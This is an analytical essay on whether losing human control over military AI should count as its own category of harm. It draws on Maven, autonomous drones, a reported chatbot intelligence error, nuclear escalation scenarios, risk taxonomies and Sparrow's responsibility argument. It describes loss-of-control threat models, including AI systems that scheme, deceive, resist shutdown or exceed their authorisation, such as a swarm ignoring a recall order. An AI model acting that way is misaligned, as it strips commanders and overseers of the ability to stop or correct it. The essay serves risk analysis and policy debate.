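# Whether loss of human control over military AI should be treated as a distinct category of harm

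## What military AI does, and what losing control of it means

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, planning, targeting, command or weapons, whether or not it was built for that purpose. It includes a missile seeker that recognises the outline of a tank, and an ordinary chatbot when an intelligence analyst uses it to read a ship's cargo list. Armed forces have automated parts of their work for decades, but newer systems do more of what used to need a trained person, such as working out what an image shows, which target should come next and what a rival's movements mean.

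Some researchers and governments worry that this reliance could lead people to lose control over how they fight and how far a war goes. They disagree about how to classify this danger. Some would list it as a separate category of AI risk. Others treat it as one way in which people could lose control of AI generally, or as the accidents and misjudgements that war has always produced, now involving new equipment. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use "control" to mean quite different things.

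### Advice, weapons and warning

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapons platform and munition for each target. A person then approves or rejects the strike.

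The US military now uses Maven on a large scale. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), published in September, quotes two Pentagon officials on its growth. One put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by the autumn. The other credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, an average of one target about every four minutes. The user count is the less reliable figure, because Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, and the official may have been counting everyone with an account.

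An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the end of the Cold War, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects, with no further order from the people who launched it. Many of the drones used in Ukraine fall slightly short of this definition. Air Force Times describes Ukrainian drone operators who build and deploy semi-autonomous targeting systems at the front. In a common arrangement, the pilot picks the target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot may then be unable to call off the attack, because the order to abort would have to travel over the same link.

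The remaining use is in warning and command, where software watches for signs of attack, sorts sensor data and passes it to the people who must respond. For nuclear weapons, specialists call the whole system nuclear command, control and communications. There is little public evidence about how AI is used there. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* cites an internal Pentagon memo from 2026 hinting that the military used models from the AI company Anthropic in areas that included nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. It is unclear from this whether the models read sensor data or tidied up maintenance records, which would carry very different risks.

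Warning systems can cause trouble even if they never fire a weapon. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that keeping machines under human control may not be enough for stability between rivals if warnings arrive faster than people can understand them. It opens with China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, when governments in the region watched the ships and aircraft for signs that the exercise was turning into something else. Software can report such movements sooner and in more detail, but that doesn't mean anyone will understand Beijing's intentions sooner.

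### In, on and out of the loop

People in the field describe the human role by its relation to the "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The close-in guns that defend warships against missiles can work this way, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for anyone to approve each burst. With humans out of the loop, nobody approves individual attacks or can intervene, which is roughly how the Harpy operates after launch.

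The three positions are useful for describing a system's design, but they give little information about what the person actually does. Maven keeps a human in the loop, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, stressed during the Iran war that people made the final targeting decisions. By then a strike on an Iranian school had killed about 170 people, most of them children. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Whether AI played any part was under investigation. According to Air Force Times, whether a human had verified the target became a central question in the inquiries. That question makes sense only because a person can follow the procedure in full and approve a target without checking it.

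### Two things called "loss of control"

People control a military AI system when they decide what it may do, judge for themselves whether it should act in each case, and can stop it in time if it does something else. In the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026), Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads the command, asks for confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This standard can go unmet because the machine does something nobody authorised, or because the people who were supposed to form the intention have stopped doing so.

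Most definitions of "loss of control" focus on the machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific survey that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide. It reserves the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind chatbots. Such a scenario would require a system with the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities.

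*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system diverges so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert outcomes that nobody wanted. This is a lower threshold than Bengio and colleagues use, because one operator losing control of one system is enough. Suppose a swarm of armed drones ignores a recall order for twenty minutes, destroys a convoy and runs out of battery. That is a loss of control under this definition, but probably not under that of Bengio and colleagues, because control came back by itself when the batteries died. The paper also describes a US Senate bill of September 2025 whose definition is broader still and includes a system that merely operates beyond its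 intended scope.

Both works recognise that people can lose control of AI without the AI misbehaving, but they give this little attention. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people adopt AI so broadly, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that human control weakens. They confine it to a footnote and a glossary entry, and refer readers to a chapter on human autonomy whose examples include users of companion apps and clinicians who detect fewer tumours unaided after months of working with AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *of* AI, where the system bypasses its safeguards, from loss of control *to* AI, where people gradually cede agency to it. They illustrate both with the citizens of the Soviet Union, who first surrendered control to a political system and later found that no one, including the leadership, fully controlled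 it. Yet the seven warning signs they propose to monitor, such as scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown, all describe the AI system's behaviour, so monitoring them would not reveal that an officer had stopped reading the evidence.

The two failures need separate names. *Loss of control over AI* means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot stop or reverse it in time. This definition is closer to the think tank's wording than to the stricter one, because in war a failure lasting a few minutes may be enough to cause serious harm. *Erosion of human agency* means that people still formally decide, but no longer form an independent judgement or have a real chance to refuse.

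Human control could erode even when the software works as designed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency oversaw Maven at the time, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that an American army corps, using about 20 people, reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to judge 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. This calculation is only an illustration, since the figures come from different settings and no unit has to work at that pace. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns of the same situation, which MINT Research's literature review *AI in War and by the Military* paraphrases as a person clicking accept, accept, accept.

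Shortage of time may not be the only problem. Researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models rely on the output even when they know it is wrong, a pattern they named "cognitive surrender" (Defense One, 2026). Automation bias is an older, related term for the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. How strong these effects are among trained military staff is a separate empirical question.

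The two failures need different remedies. A reliable off-switch is a good remedy for a drone that keeps attacking after its recall, but it doesn't help a targeting cell whose members have stopped using their own judgment, because they see no reason to press it. The two failures can also occur together. A system that strays outside its orders will do so for longer if the people watching it have got used to agreeing with it.

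### Unintended escalation

Escalation is growth in the scale or severity of a conflict. It is deliberate when leaders choose it. AI helped the United States hit 13,000 targets in Iran very quickly, but that escalation was deliberate because the government had ordered a large campaign. Escalation is unintended when a conflict grows beyond what leaders on either side chose.

A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows how AI could contribute to a conflict. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an intelligence report that wrongly said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war." Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells how an analyst at Special Operations Command, which Bradley heads,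 entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the error and called off the operation.

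The account rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one person's estimate of what China would have done.

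If the story is accurate, no loss of control over AI occurred. The chatbot did not exceed its authorisation, and people stopped the operation once they decided to. CNN likewise distinguished AI "going out of control" from people making momentous decisions based on false information that AI generates. Human agency was weakened but not lost, since somebody did check, though only after the planes had taken off.

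"Unintended" is a slightly awkward word for the boarding, because commanders would have ordered it deliberately. But they would not have chosen a confrontation with China over cargo that wasn't there. Students of war call this inadvertent escalation, where an intended act affects the other side in ways that the people who ordered it did not want or foresee. They use "accidental" for acts that nobody ordered, such as a missile hitting the wrong ship. Bad advice and weakened judgement are more likely to cause inadvertent escalation, while a weapon that its operators cannot stop is more likely to cause accidental escalation. Either failure can also happen without escalation, as when a runaway drone comes down in a field.

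### Where existing lists of AI risks put the danger

Military use is largely outside the scope of Bengio and colleagues' work. They cover only general-purpose AI and its "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of its capabilities, which they sort into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their table of contents lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, but not armed forces, targeting or autonomous weapons. Their examples of critical settings, where a loss of control would do most harm, are energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing.

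The exclusion is not clear-cut. Software that only identifies vehicles in drone footage is outside the scope because it is not general-purpose, but a chatbot is still general-purpose when an intelligence analyst uses it. The error over the Chinese ship would fit under their heading "reliability challenges", which covers systems that fabricate information or give misleading advice. Their categories can therefore cover some individual military failures without anyone assessing the military setting as such.

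Other lists mention war, but under different headings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and discusses military AI as part of the race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, puts the danger from military AI under loss of control, which can happen if militaries "grow so dependent on automation that humans no longer have meaningful control".

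Peter Slattery and colleagues started the MIT AI Risk Repository in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier documents. They sort each risk by cause, meaning whether a human or an AI brought about the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. They also sort each risk into one of seven subject areas, such as misinformation or malicious actors.

| List | Where the military danger goes |
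|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No military heading. Parts of it fit under malfunctions (unreliable output, loss of control) and systemic risks (over-reliance) |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Arms race: a subsection on military AI within "AI race" |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Loss of control, through military dependence on automation |
| MIT repository, by domain | Split between weapons misuse, competitive dynamics, loss of human agency, and AI that pursues its own goals |
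| MIT repository, by cause | No subject headings. The place depends on who or what caused the harm, intent and timing |

None of these lists gives the danger its own top-level heading, though the 2023 overview comes closest, with its subsection. The headings in the table describe different kinds of things, and one episode can involve all of them, so the five lists aren't verdicts on the same question. "AI race" refers to a pressure that leads people to take risks, "malfunction" to a way a system can fail, and "weapons misuse" to someone's purpose.

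How the ship case is classified affects which remedy it suggests. Under the repository's causal scheme, it could correctly be entered either as an AI unintentionally misreading a cargo list after deployment or as a human unintentionally spreading an unchecked claim. The first entry suggests a more accurate model, and the second suggests a rule about verifying intelligence.

### Four tests for a distinct category

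A distinct category of harm is a class of risk worth listing separately because its causes, damage or remedies differ from those of other classes. One can check whether a risk meets this definition by asking four questions.

1. Does the danger have its own causal mechanism? The mechanism would have to operate in military use and be absent, or much weaker, elsewhere. An officer who trusts a targeting screen too much and a doctor who trusts a diagnostic screen too much make the same kind of mistake, so automation bias alone would not pass. Two hostile automated forces that react to each other might.

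2. Does it do its own kind of damage? Death and destruction in war are not new, and a larger quantity of them is not a new kind. A war that no government chose is a better candidate, provided that it differs from the wars people have previously feared stumbling into by accident.

3. Does it have its own responsible actors and remedies? Defence ministries, commanders and treaty negotiators would have to hold the means of prevention, and those means would have to differ from what AI companies do when they train and test models. This is often why list-makers separate risks that look alike. Bengio and colleagues put cyberattacks and biological weapons in separate sections although both are malicious use, and the defences have little in common: software patches in one case, control of laboratory materials and knowledge in the other.

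4. Can one list it without counting the same risk twice? The near miss with the Chinese ship could appear under unreliable output, under over-reliance and again under a military heading. Anyone who added up the three entries would overstate the danger.

A yes to any of the first three questions is a reason to list the danger separately, though three make a stronger case than one. The question about double counting is different because it depends on the list as much as on the danger. Overlap is common in risk lists, and an editor can often fix it by redefining the neighbouring entries, for instance by moving every military case out of "over-reliance". If the new heading would contain only cases taken from its neighbours, with the same causes and remedies, adding a label to the existing entries would work just as well.

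## The case for a separate category

Supporters of a separate category believe it would include cases that related categories don't cover, and they make two independent arguments. Some say that war removes the safeguards that keep AI errors small in civilian life, so ordinary software becomes much more dangerous once an army relies on it. Others say that letting a machine decide to kill someone is wrong in itself, even if the war stays small and no civilian dies.

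### The argument from consequences

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has a top-level heading for the danger, unlike the five lists compared above. In that report, Garcia (2026) treats "AI in military decision-making", numbered Risk 4, as a catastrophic risk of its own. Garcia is mainly concerned with decision-support systems, and with the possibility that leaders start a conflict that then escalates too fast for them to control.

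In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues reach a similar view from an engineering perspective, calling AI-powered weapons "a distinct new category". They propose two criteria for membership. The system must depend on machine learning, software that learns patterns from data instead of following written rules, in a way that creates risks such as misidentified targets or poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings. The machine learning must also contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight. These criteria include Maven, although it only advises, and exclude the autonomous Harpy, because its simple radar homing is predictable.

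The case for treating military AI differently rests on five features of war: an opponent who tries to deceive the system, scarce data from real combat, secrecy, pressure to act first, and authority to kill. Each weakens a safeguard that civilian users of AI can normally count on.

Military AI faces enemies who study it and change what reaches its sensors, while most civilian AI has no such opponent. A hospital that has tested its tumour-detection software on last year's patients can expect roughly the same accuracy next year, because tumours don't change to evade the software. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), other countermeasures, and unforeseen interactions with the enemy's own weapons as wartime problems. It concludes that autonomous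 weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, when these problems are weaker or absent. Banks also face opponents, since fraudsters constantly probe their software. But banks see thousands of small attacks and can correct the software after each one, whereas an army may not encounter its enemy's most effective trick until the first day of a war.

The lack of combat data makes this worse. A company can test self-driving cars on the streets where they will drive, but armies have to rely mostly on exercises. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how exercises can mislead. Engineers train a targeting model on images from many landscapes but hold the field trials only in temperate Europe, and the adjustments they make after each trial fit the model more closely to European conditions. Its performance in the tropics may then fall, although the training images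 included the tropics, and nobody finds out until the army fights there. This weakness, which engineers call brittleness, is well documented in civilian AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that governments unsure of what their weapons can do may overspend on them, and may even look for a conflict in which to try them out, though they name no war that began this way.

Civilian developers also learn about many faults from outsiders. Academics test chatbots, journalists report failures, and air crash investigators publish their findings so that other airlines can fix the same part. Military secrecy prevents most of this scrutiny. It also affects rivals because, as Garcia notes, states tend to assume the worst when they cannot see what the other side's AI does.

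Openness alone might not help much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that military AI presents arms control with a new class of problems, because nobody can yet verify how a model will behave. The paper contrasts this with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for AI models. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but their methods aren't mature enough for experts on both sides to accept the results as conclusive.

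The same gap would matter after an accident. If an AI-controlled drone sinks another country's patrol boat, the government operating the drone has to persuade that country that nobody ordered the attack and that it won't happen again. It may be unable to show either. Fujimoto and Benz concede that governments have never agreed on formal verification for biological weapons, where civilian and military research overlap heavily and private industry is involved. The problem is therefore much less new when AI is compared with biological weapons than when it is compared with missiles.

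Perhaps the simplest civilian safeguard is to stop when in doubt, as when a doctor orders another scan or a self-driving car pulls over. In a crisis between armed states, waiting can look like the riskier choice, because a side that expects an attack may lose its weapons if it waits. Garcia fears that faster, AI-assisted operations would push leaders to authorise a response before they understood the situation.

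Fujimoto and Benz recall the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Procedure required him to notify the leadership, but he trusted his intuition and declared a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could allow that kind of disobedience. The question is fair, although the false alarm also shows that automated warning was dangerous long before modern AI.

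Finally, civilian engineers can treat any death as a failure and design the machine to fall back on a harmless state. Nobody can design a weapon entirely that way, because its users want it to kill some people and spare others, and the line between them depends on law and context. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue that risk frameworks for civilian AI don't carry over to war, partly because combatants and noncombatants have different prerogatives and different acceptable levels of risk. Their own framework, however, adapts one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which breaks a risk down into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, so a danger that needs its own risk model apparently doesn't always need new concepts.

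All five features exist somewhere outside war. People who defend computer networks face clever opponents, work in secret and may have to react in seconds, and armed police have authority to kill. The argument is therefore more convincing when it rests on the combination. One safeguard can make up for another. Poor testing matters less if a person has time to check, and a wrong decision matters less if someone can reverse it or explain it. In a war, all these safeguards may be weak at once. If the features do compound in practice, that would be a decent answer to the demand for a causal mechanism that is much weaker elsewhere. But this is still an inference. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, like Fujimoto and Benz, reason largely from how AI behaves in laboratories and civilian products, and Garcia describes ways things could go wrong without estimating their likelihood.

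### Swarms, nuclear weapons and the size of the danger

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on global catastrophic risk, ask how much harm military AI could do. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people, across at least several regions, within minutes to several years.

They conclude that swarms of small autonomous drones probably won't reach that threshold in the near term. They use Anthony Aguirre's estimate that a small killer drone might cost $100. If half the drones fail, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones. These would cost $20 million, or $40 million if the figure is doubled to allow for delivery. A Minuteman III nuclear missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, so a state that already has such missiles would gain little extra destructive power from a swarm.

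Maas and colleagues also doubt that anyone could obtain enough drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the whole world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That forecast now looks far too low. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Russia had launched more than 2,800 drones of a single type, the Lancet. The comparison with nuclear weapons is now the better reason to doubt that swarms would be a global catastrophe.

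AI in and around nuclear forces worries Maas and colleagues much more. They describe six ways in which it could make nuclear war more likely:

1. A state lets AI authorise a launch, or draw up the target list once someone has ordered one.
2. AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders believe that it has, and they decide in haste.
3. AI fails in something that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electrical grid or a computer system that supplies intelligence.
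4. AI-generated disinformation misleads the people who decide. A third country might spread it in order to set two rivals against each other.
5. Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command networks, or into conventional systems that share equipment with them, and the victim takes the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.
6. AI helps a state to find its rival's hidden weapons, for instance by tracking submarines with naval drones. A first strike then looks more likely to succeed, and both sides know it.

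Only the first of these requires giving a machine authority over nuclear weapons, and Maas and colleagues found few states that seemed interested in doing so. In most of the others, people still make the decision, and in the submarine example the AI does exactly what its operators want. A promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear launches would therefore leave much of the danger in place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would go further and forbid AI to make launch decisions even under human oversight. They would also ban or tightly limit AI that only advises on nuclear strategy, and ban "AI generals", systems that issue orders to human soldiers.

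The nuclear scenarios support a separate category more because the causes and remedies differ than because the damage would be new. Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe that few civilian uses could match, in ways that a company testing a chatbot would have no reason to examine. But that catastrophe would be a nuclear war, which people have feared for some eighty years.

### The moral argument

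The moral objection to delegating killing to machines does not depend on error rates or on whether a war escalates. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) sets out the idea that it matters how people die as well as whether they die. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, said that people whom a machine targets "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons."

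One argument for a separate category is that human control leaves room for mercy. A soldier with an enemy fighter in the sights can hold fire even where the law permits the shot, perhaps because the fighter looks about fifteen. A weapon that compares sensor readings with a stored description fires when they match, so its victim loses the chance that someone might decide not to shoot.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects on different grounds in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that in a just war someone must be answerable for each death. In his view, an army that drops this requirement treats its enemies like vermin and leaves their families unable to learn who killed them and why. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It correctly detected the surrender and attacked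 anyway, for example because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done the same, prosecutors would call it a war crime.

Sparrow considers who might be blamed. If the programmers warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it will make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander looks like a better candidate, because officers who order artillery fire accept the risk that shells will land off target and answer for the result. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and the more the machine really chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer. The machine itself can't take the blame, because punishment makes sense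 only for something that can suffer in a way that people take seriously. If engineers ever built such a machine, it would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer avoid losses that matter morally.

He compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is too immature to bear the blame. Using such weapons therefore wrongs either the victims, because nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or an officer, who is held responsible for something they could not control.

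Sparrow does not think ordinary cruise missiles raise this problem. He also does not think human approval of each strike will solve it for long, because a side that removes the human can act faster and no longer depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam.

### Can a commander answer for the machine?

The obvious reply is that the commander remains responsible. The ICRC takes this view of the law, although it also wants new limits on the weapons. According to its 2026 paper, a person, never the machine, makes the decision to attack by activating the weapon. That person must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. An officer who cannot predict the weapon well enough to make this judgement should therefore not activate it. On this account, the officer in Sparrow's example could be at fault for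 releasing the aircraft, whatever it did afterwards.

This closes much of the gap, though probably not all of it. Sooner or later an officer will take every reasonable precaution and the weapon will still bomb people who are surrendering. Sparrow accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that by their nature make such deaths typical. The disagreement is therefore partly about how predictable the weapons are, and the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable ones would remove many of the cases that trouble him.

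In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for whatever the machines do, which they call a "blank check". This would give victims' families someone to hold to account, but that person might have had no more control over the killing than Sparrow's officer.

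*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, rejects the whole argument and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow's position does have a weak point, because it requires a machine that chooses freely enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not freely enough to bear any itself. Child soldiers may fit that description, but it is not obvious that any weapon does, or that an army would want one that did.

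### Would machines spare more civilians?

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that greater precision and reliability could reduce civilian deaths. In its 2018 report, the ICRC calls this the primary ethical argument for them. It responds that precision depends on how people design and use a weapon, and that claims of reduced risk to civilians lack supporting evidence. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that these technologies often increase the risks.

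Suppose evidence showed that autonomous weapons kill half as many civilians as soldiers do in the same kind of fighting. Someone who holds firmly to the argument from dignity would still have to object, in effect accepting more civilian deaths so that a human judgement preceded each attack. Many people will find that very hard to defend. A more moderate version of the argument would treat the loss of human judgement as one serious harm among others, which saving enough lives could outweigh.

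Older weapons create another difficulty, because a gunner who shells a trench makes no judgement about each soldier in it. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to express respect for enemy combatants. A 2016 reply with the same main title calls this difference illusory.

The ICRC's 2018 report draws a more concrete distinction. A gunner picks a particular target at a particular place and moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon supplies a description of a target, an area and a period of time, and doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike. This difference seems real, but it puts anti-personnel landmines in the same class as autonomous weapons, even though a landmine contains no AI. Sparrow accepts that implication, and he thinks part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for whom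 they kill.

### Two different categories

The two arguments draw their boundaries in different places, as a few examples show.

| System or event | Does the argument from consequences cover it? | Does the moral argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early-warning software that uses machine learning | Yes, this is the gravest case | No, unless it can also order a launch |
| The chatbot error over the Chinese ship | Yes | No |
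| Maven, when a person judges each target | Yes | Not clearly |
| A reliable sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Only weakly | Yes |
| An anti-personnel landmine | No | Yes |
| A ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles | Partly, if it could fire on the wrong aircraft in a crisis | Barely, since its targets are objects |

The ICRC's policy treats autonomous weapons separately from AI decision support. Its 2026 paper counts weapons as autonomous whether or not they use AI, and excludes decision-support systems from its scope. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target human beings, and regulating the rest. The ICRC has no comparable list of prohibitions for decision support. Its *AI in Military Decision Making* refers instead to 16 preliminary recommendations for responsible use, which the ICRC submitted to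 the UN in April 2025. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for a binding agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons in August 2026.

The moral objection and the risk of escalation call for different remedies. A treaty against autonomous weapons that target people would meet most of the moral objection but would not change nuclear warning software. Better testing and reliable channels for explaining accidents would make escalation less likely, but would not satisfy someone who objects to a sentry gun that works perfectly. A single heading for both would have to combine a ban on one set of machines with safety standards for another, largely different set. If the concern is wars that escalate further than anyone chose, the argument from consequences is the relevant one, and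 Garcia's heading, military decision-making, fits it better than "autonomous weapons" does.

The categories could still overlap in a targeting cell. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display labels each approaching aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot fires, but relies on the software for the most important judgement. The ICRC's 2018 report likewise raises the question of when people have, in practice, handed over a decision. If officers routinely approve targets without judging them, the people they kill are denied a human judgement just as the victims of an autonomous weapon are, so the moral argument also applies to decision support.

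## The case that it is one route to a general loss of control over AI

Other researchers ask how people could lose control of an AI system in any setting, and treat the armed forces as one setting among several, alongside power grids and AI laboratories. If they are right, harms should be categorized by how control is lost rather than where. Similarly, a general medical textbook has a chapter on pneumonia but no separate chapter on pneumonia in soldiers, even if soldiers in crowded barracks catch it more often. An army still has to plan for pneumonia, but the disease and most of the treatment are the same as for civilians.

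This position depends on a good general account of lost control, and there are at least two. Under the first, control is lost when an AI system malfunctions or pursues the wrong aims, and under the second, when people can no longer get what they set out to get, whatever the AI did. Some military cases count as lost control under one account but not the other.

### A scale from nuisance to extinction

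Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to find out what people mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate how much harm the outcome would do. They place these on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system and any harm it has already set off, such as a fire started by a drone that has since been switched off.

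The axes define three classes. A *deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

The line between deviation and bounded loss lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They put the top of the scale at $550 trillion. Because the range is so wide, the scale is logarithmic:

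position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion line therefore falls at 62. Three military cases show how the scale works. The bombing case comes from Stix and colleagues. The other two cases, and the costs of $10 million and $500 billion, are only illustrations.

| Case | Assumed cost | Position | Can people stop it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm ignores its recall order for twenty minutes and destroys a convoy | $10 million | 47 | Yes, at the latest when the batteries run out | Deviation |
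| An AI system escalates a conflict until both sides bomb each other | $500 billion | 79 | Eventually, and the damage stays within a region | Bounded |
| A faulty AI warning system leads to a nuclear war whose smoke ruins harvests for years, and humanity never recovers | $550 trillion | 100 | No | Strict |

The scale assigns a class based on the damage and how hard it is to stop, whether or not an army was running the system. A blackout that cost $500 billion would sit at the same point as the bombing. This makes the scale attractive to anyone who wants a single category.

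But it fits war rather badly. A missile that hits a school may destroy only a few million dollars' worth of property, whereas an American destroyer costs more than $2 billion, so one accidental sinking could cross the threshold by itself. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that money is an imperfect proxy and mention health or wellbeing as alternatives. They also use the same cost estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot separate a disaster that is over in a minute from an equally expensive one that lasts for months. That difference matters in war because it determines whether leaders have time to step in. The upper limit of the bounded class is also almost 400,000 times its lower one, so the class includes both the sunken destroyer and a nuclear war that kills a hundred million people but leaves humanity able to recover.

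Small events are a more serious problem, because Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. The near miss over the Chinese ship destroyed nothing and would hardly count under their scheme, but the same error might have led to a bounded loss of control if the check had been slower. They do accept that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" and that an event can cascade from one class into the next. In a crisis between armed states, a large loss of control may usually begin this way.

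### What the system can reach

Researchers have not agreed on which abilities would let a model escape control, so Stix and colleagues focus on three things that the people deploying it can decide.

The *deployment context* is where a system is used and what it is used for. A model that transcribes old documents in a military archive poses a very different risk from the same model in a targeting system. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection. *Permissions* are what its operators authorise it to do with them. A planning assistant might be connected to the network that carries strike orders (an affordance) but have permission only to read what is there.

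Stix and colleagues say society is in a "state of vulnerability" when a capable AI system has enough access in a sensitive enough place. A loss of control then needs only a trigger, which may be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a malfunction unrelated to its goals. They think a loss of control is implausible without one of these triggers. But they expect competition to push people into granting more and more access, and nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, so they conclude that every deployment carries some risk of losing control.

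How worrying this is depends on the yearly chance of disaster, which Stix and colleagues don't estimate. A yearly chance of 1% adds up to about 63% over a century, while a yearly chance of 0.01% adds up to about 1%. Stix and colleagues' argument shows that the danger would never reach zero, but not that a disaster is likely on any timescale people plan for.

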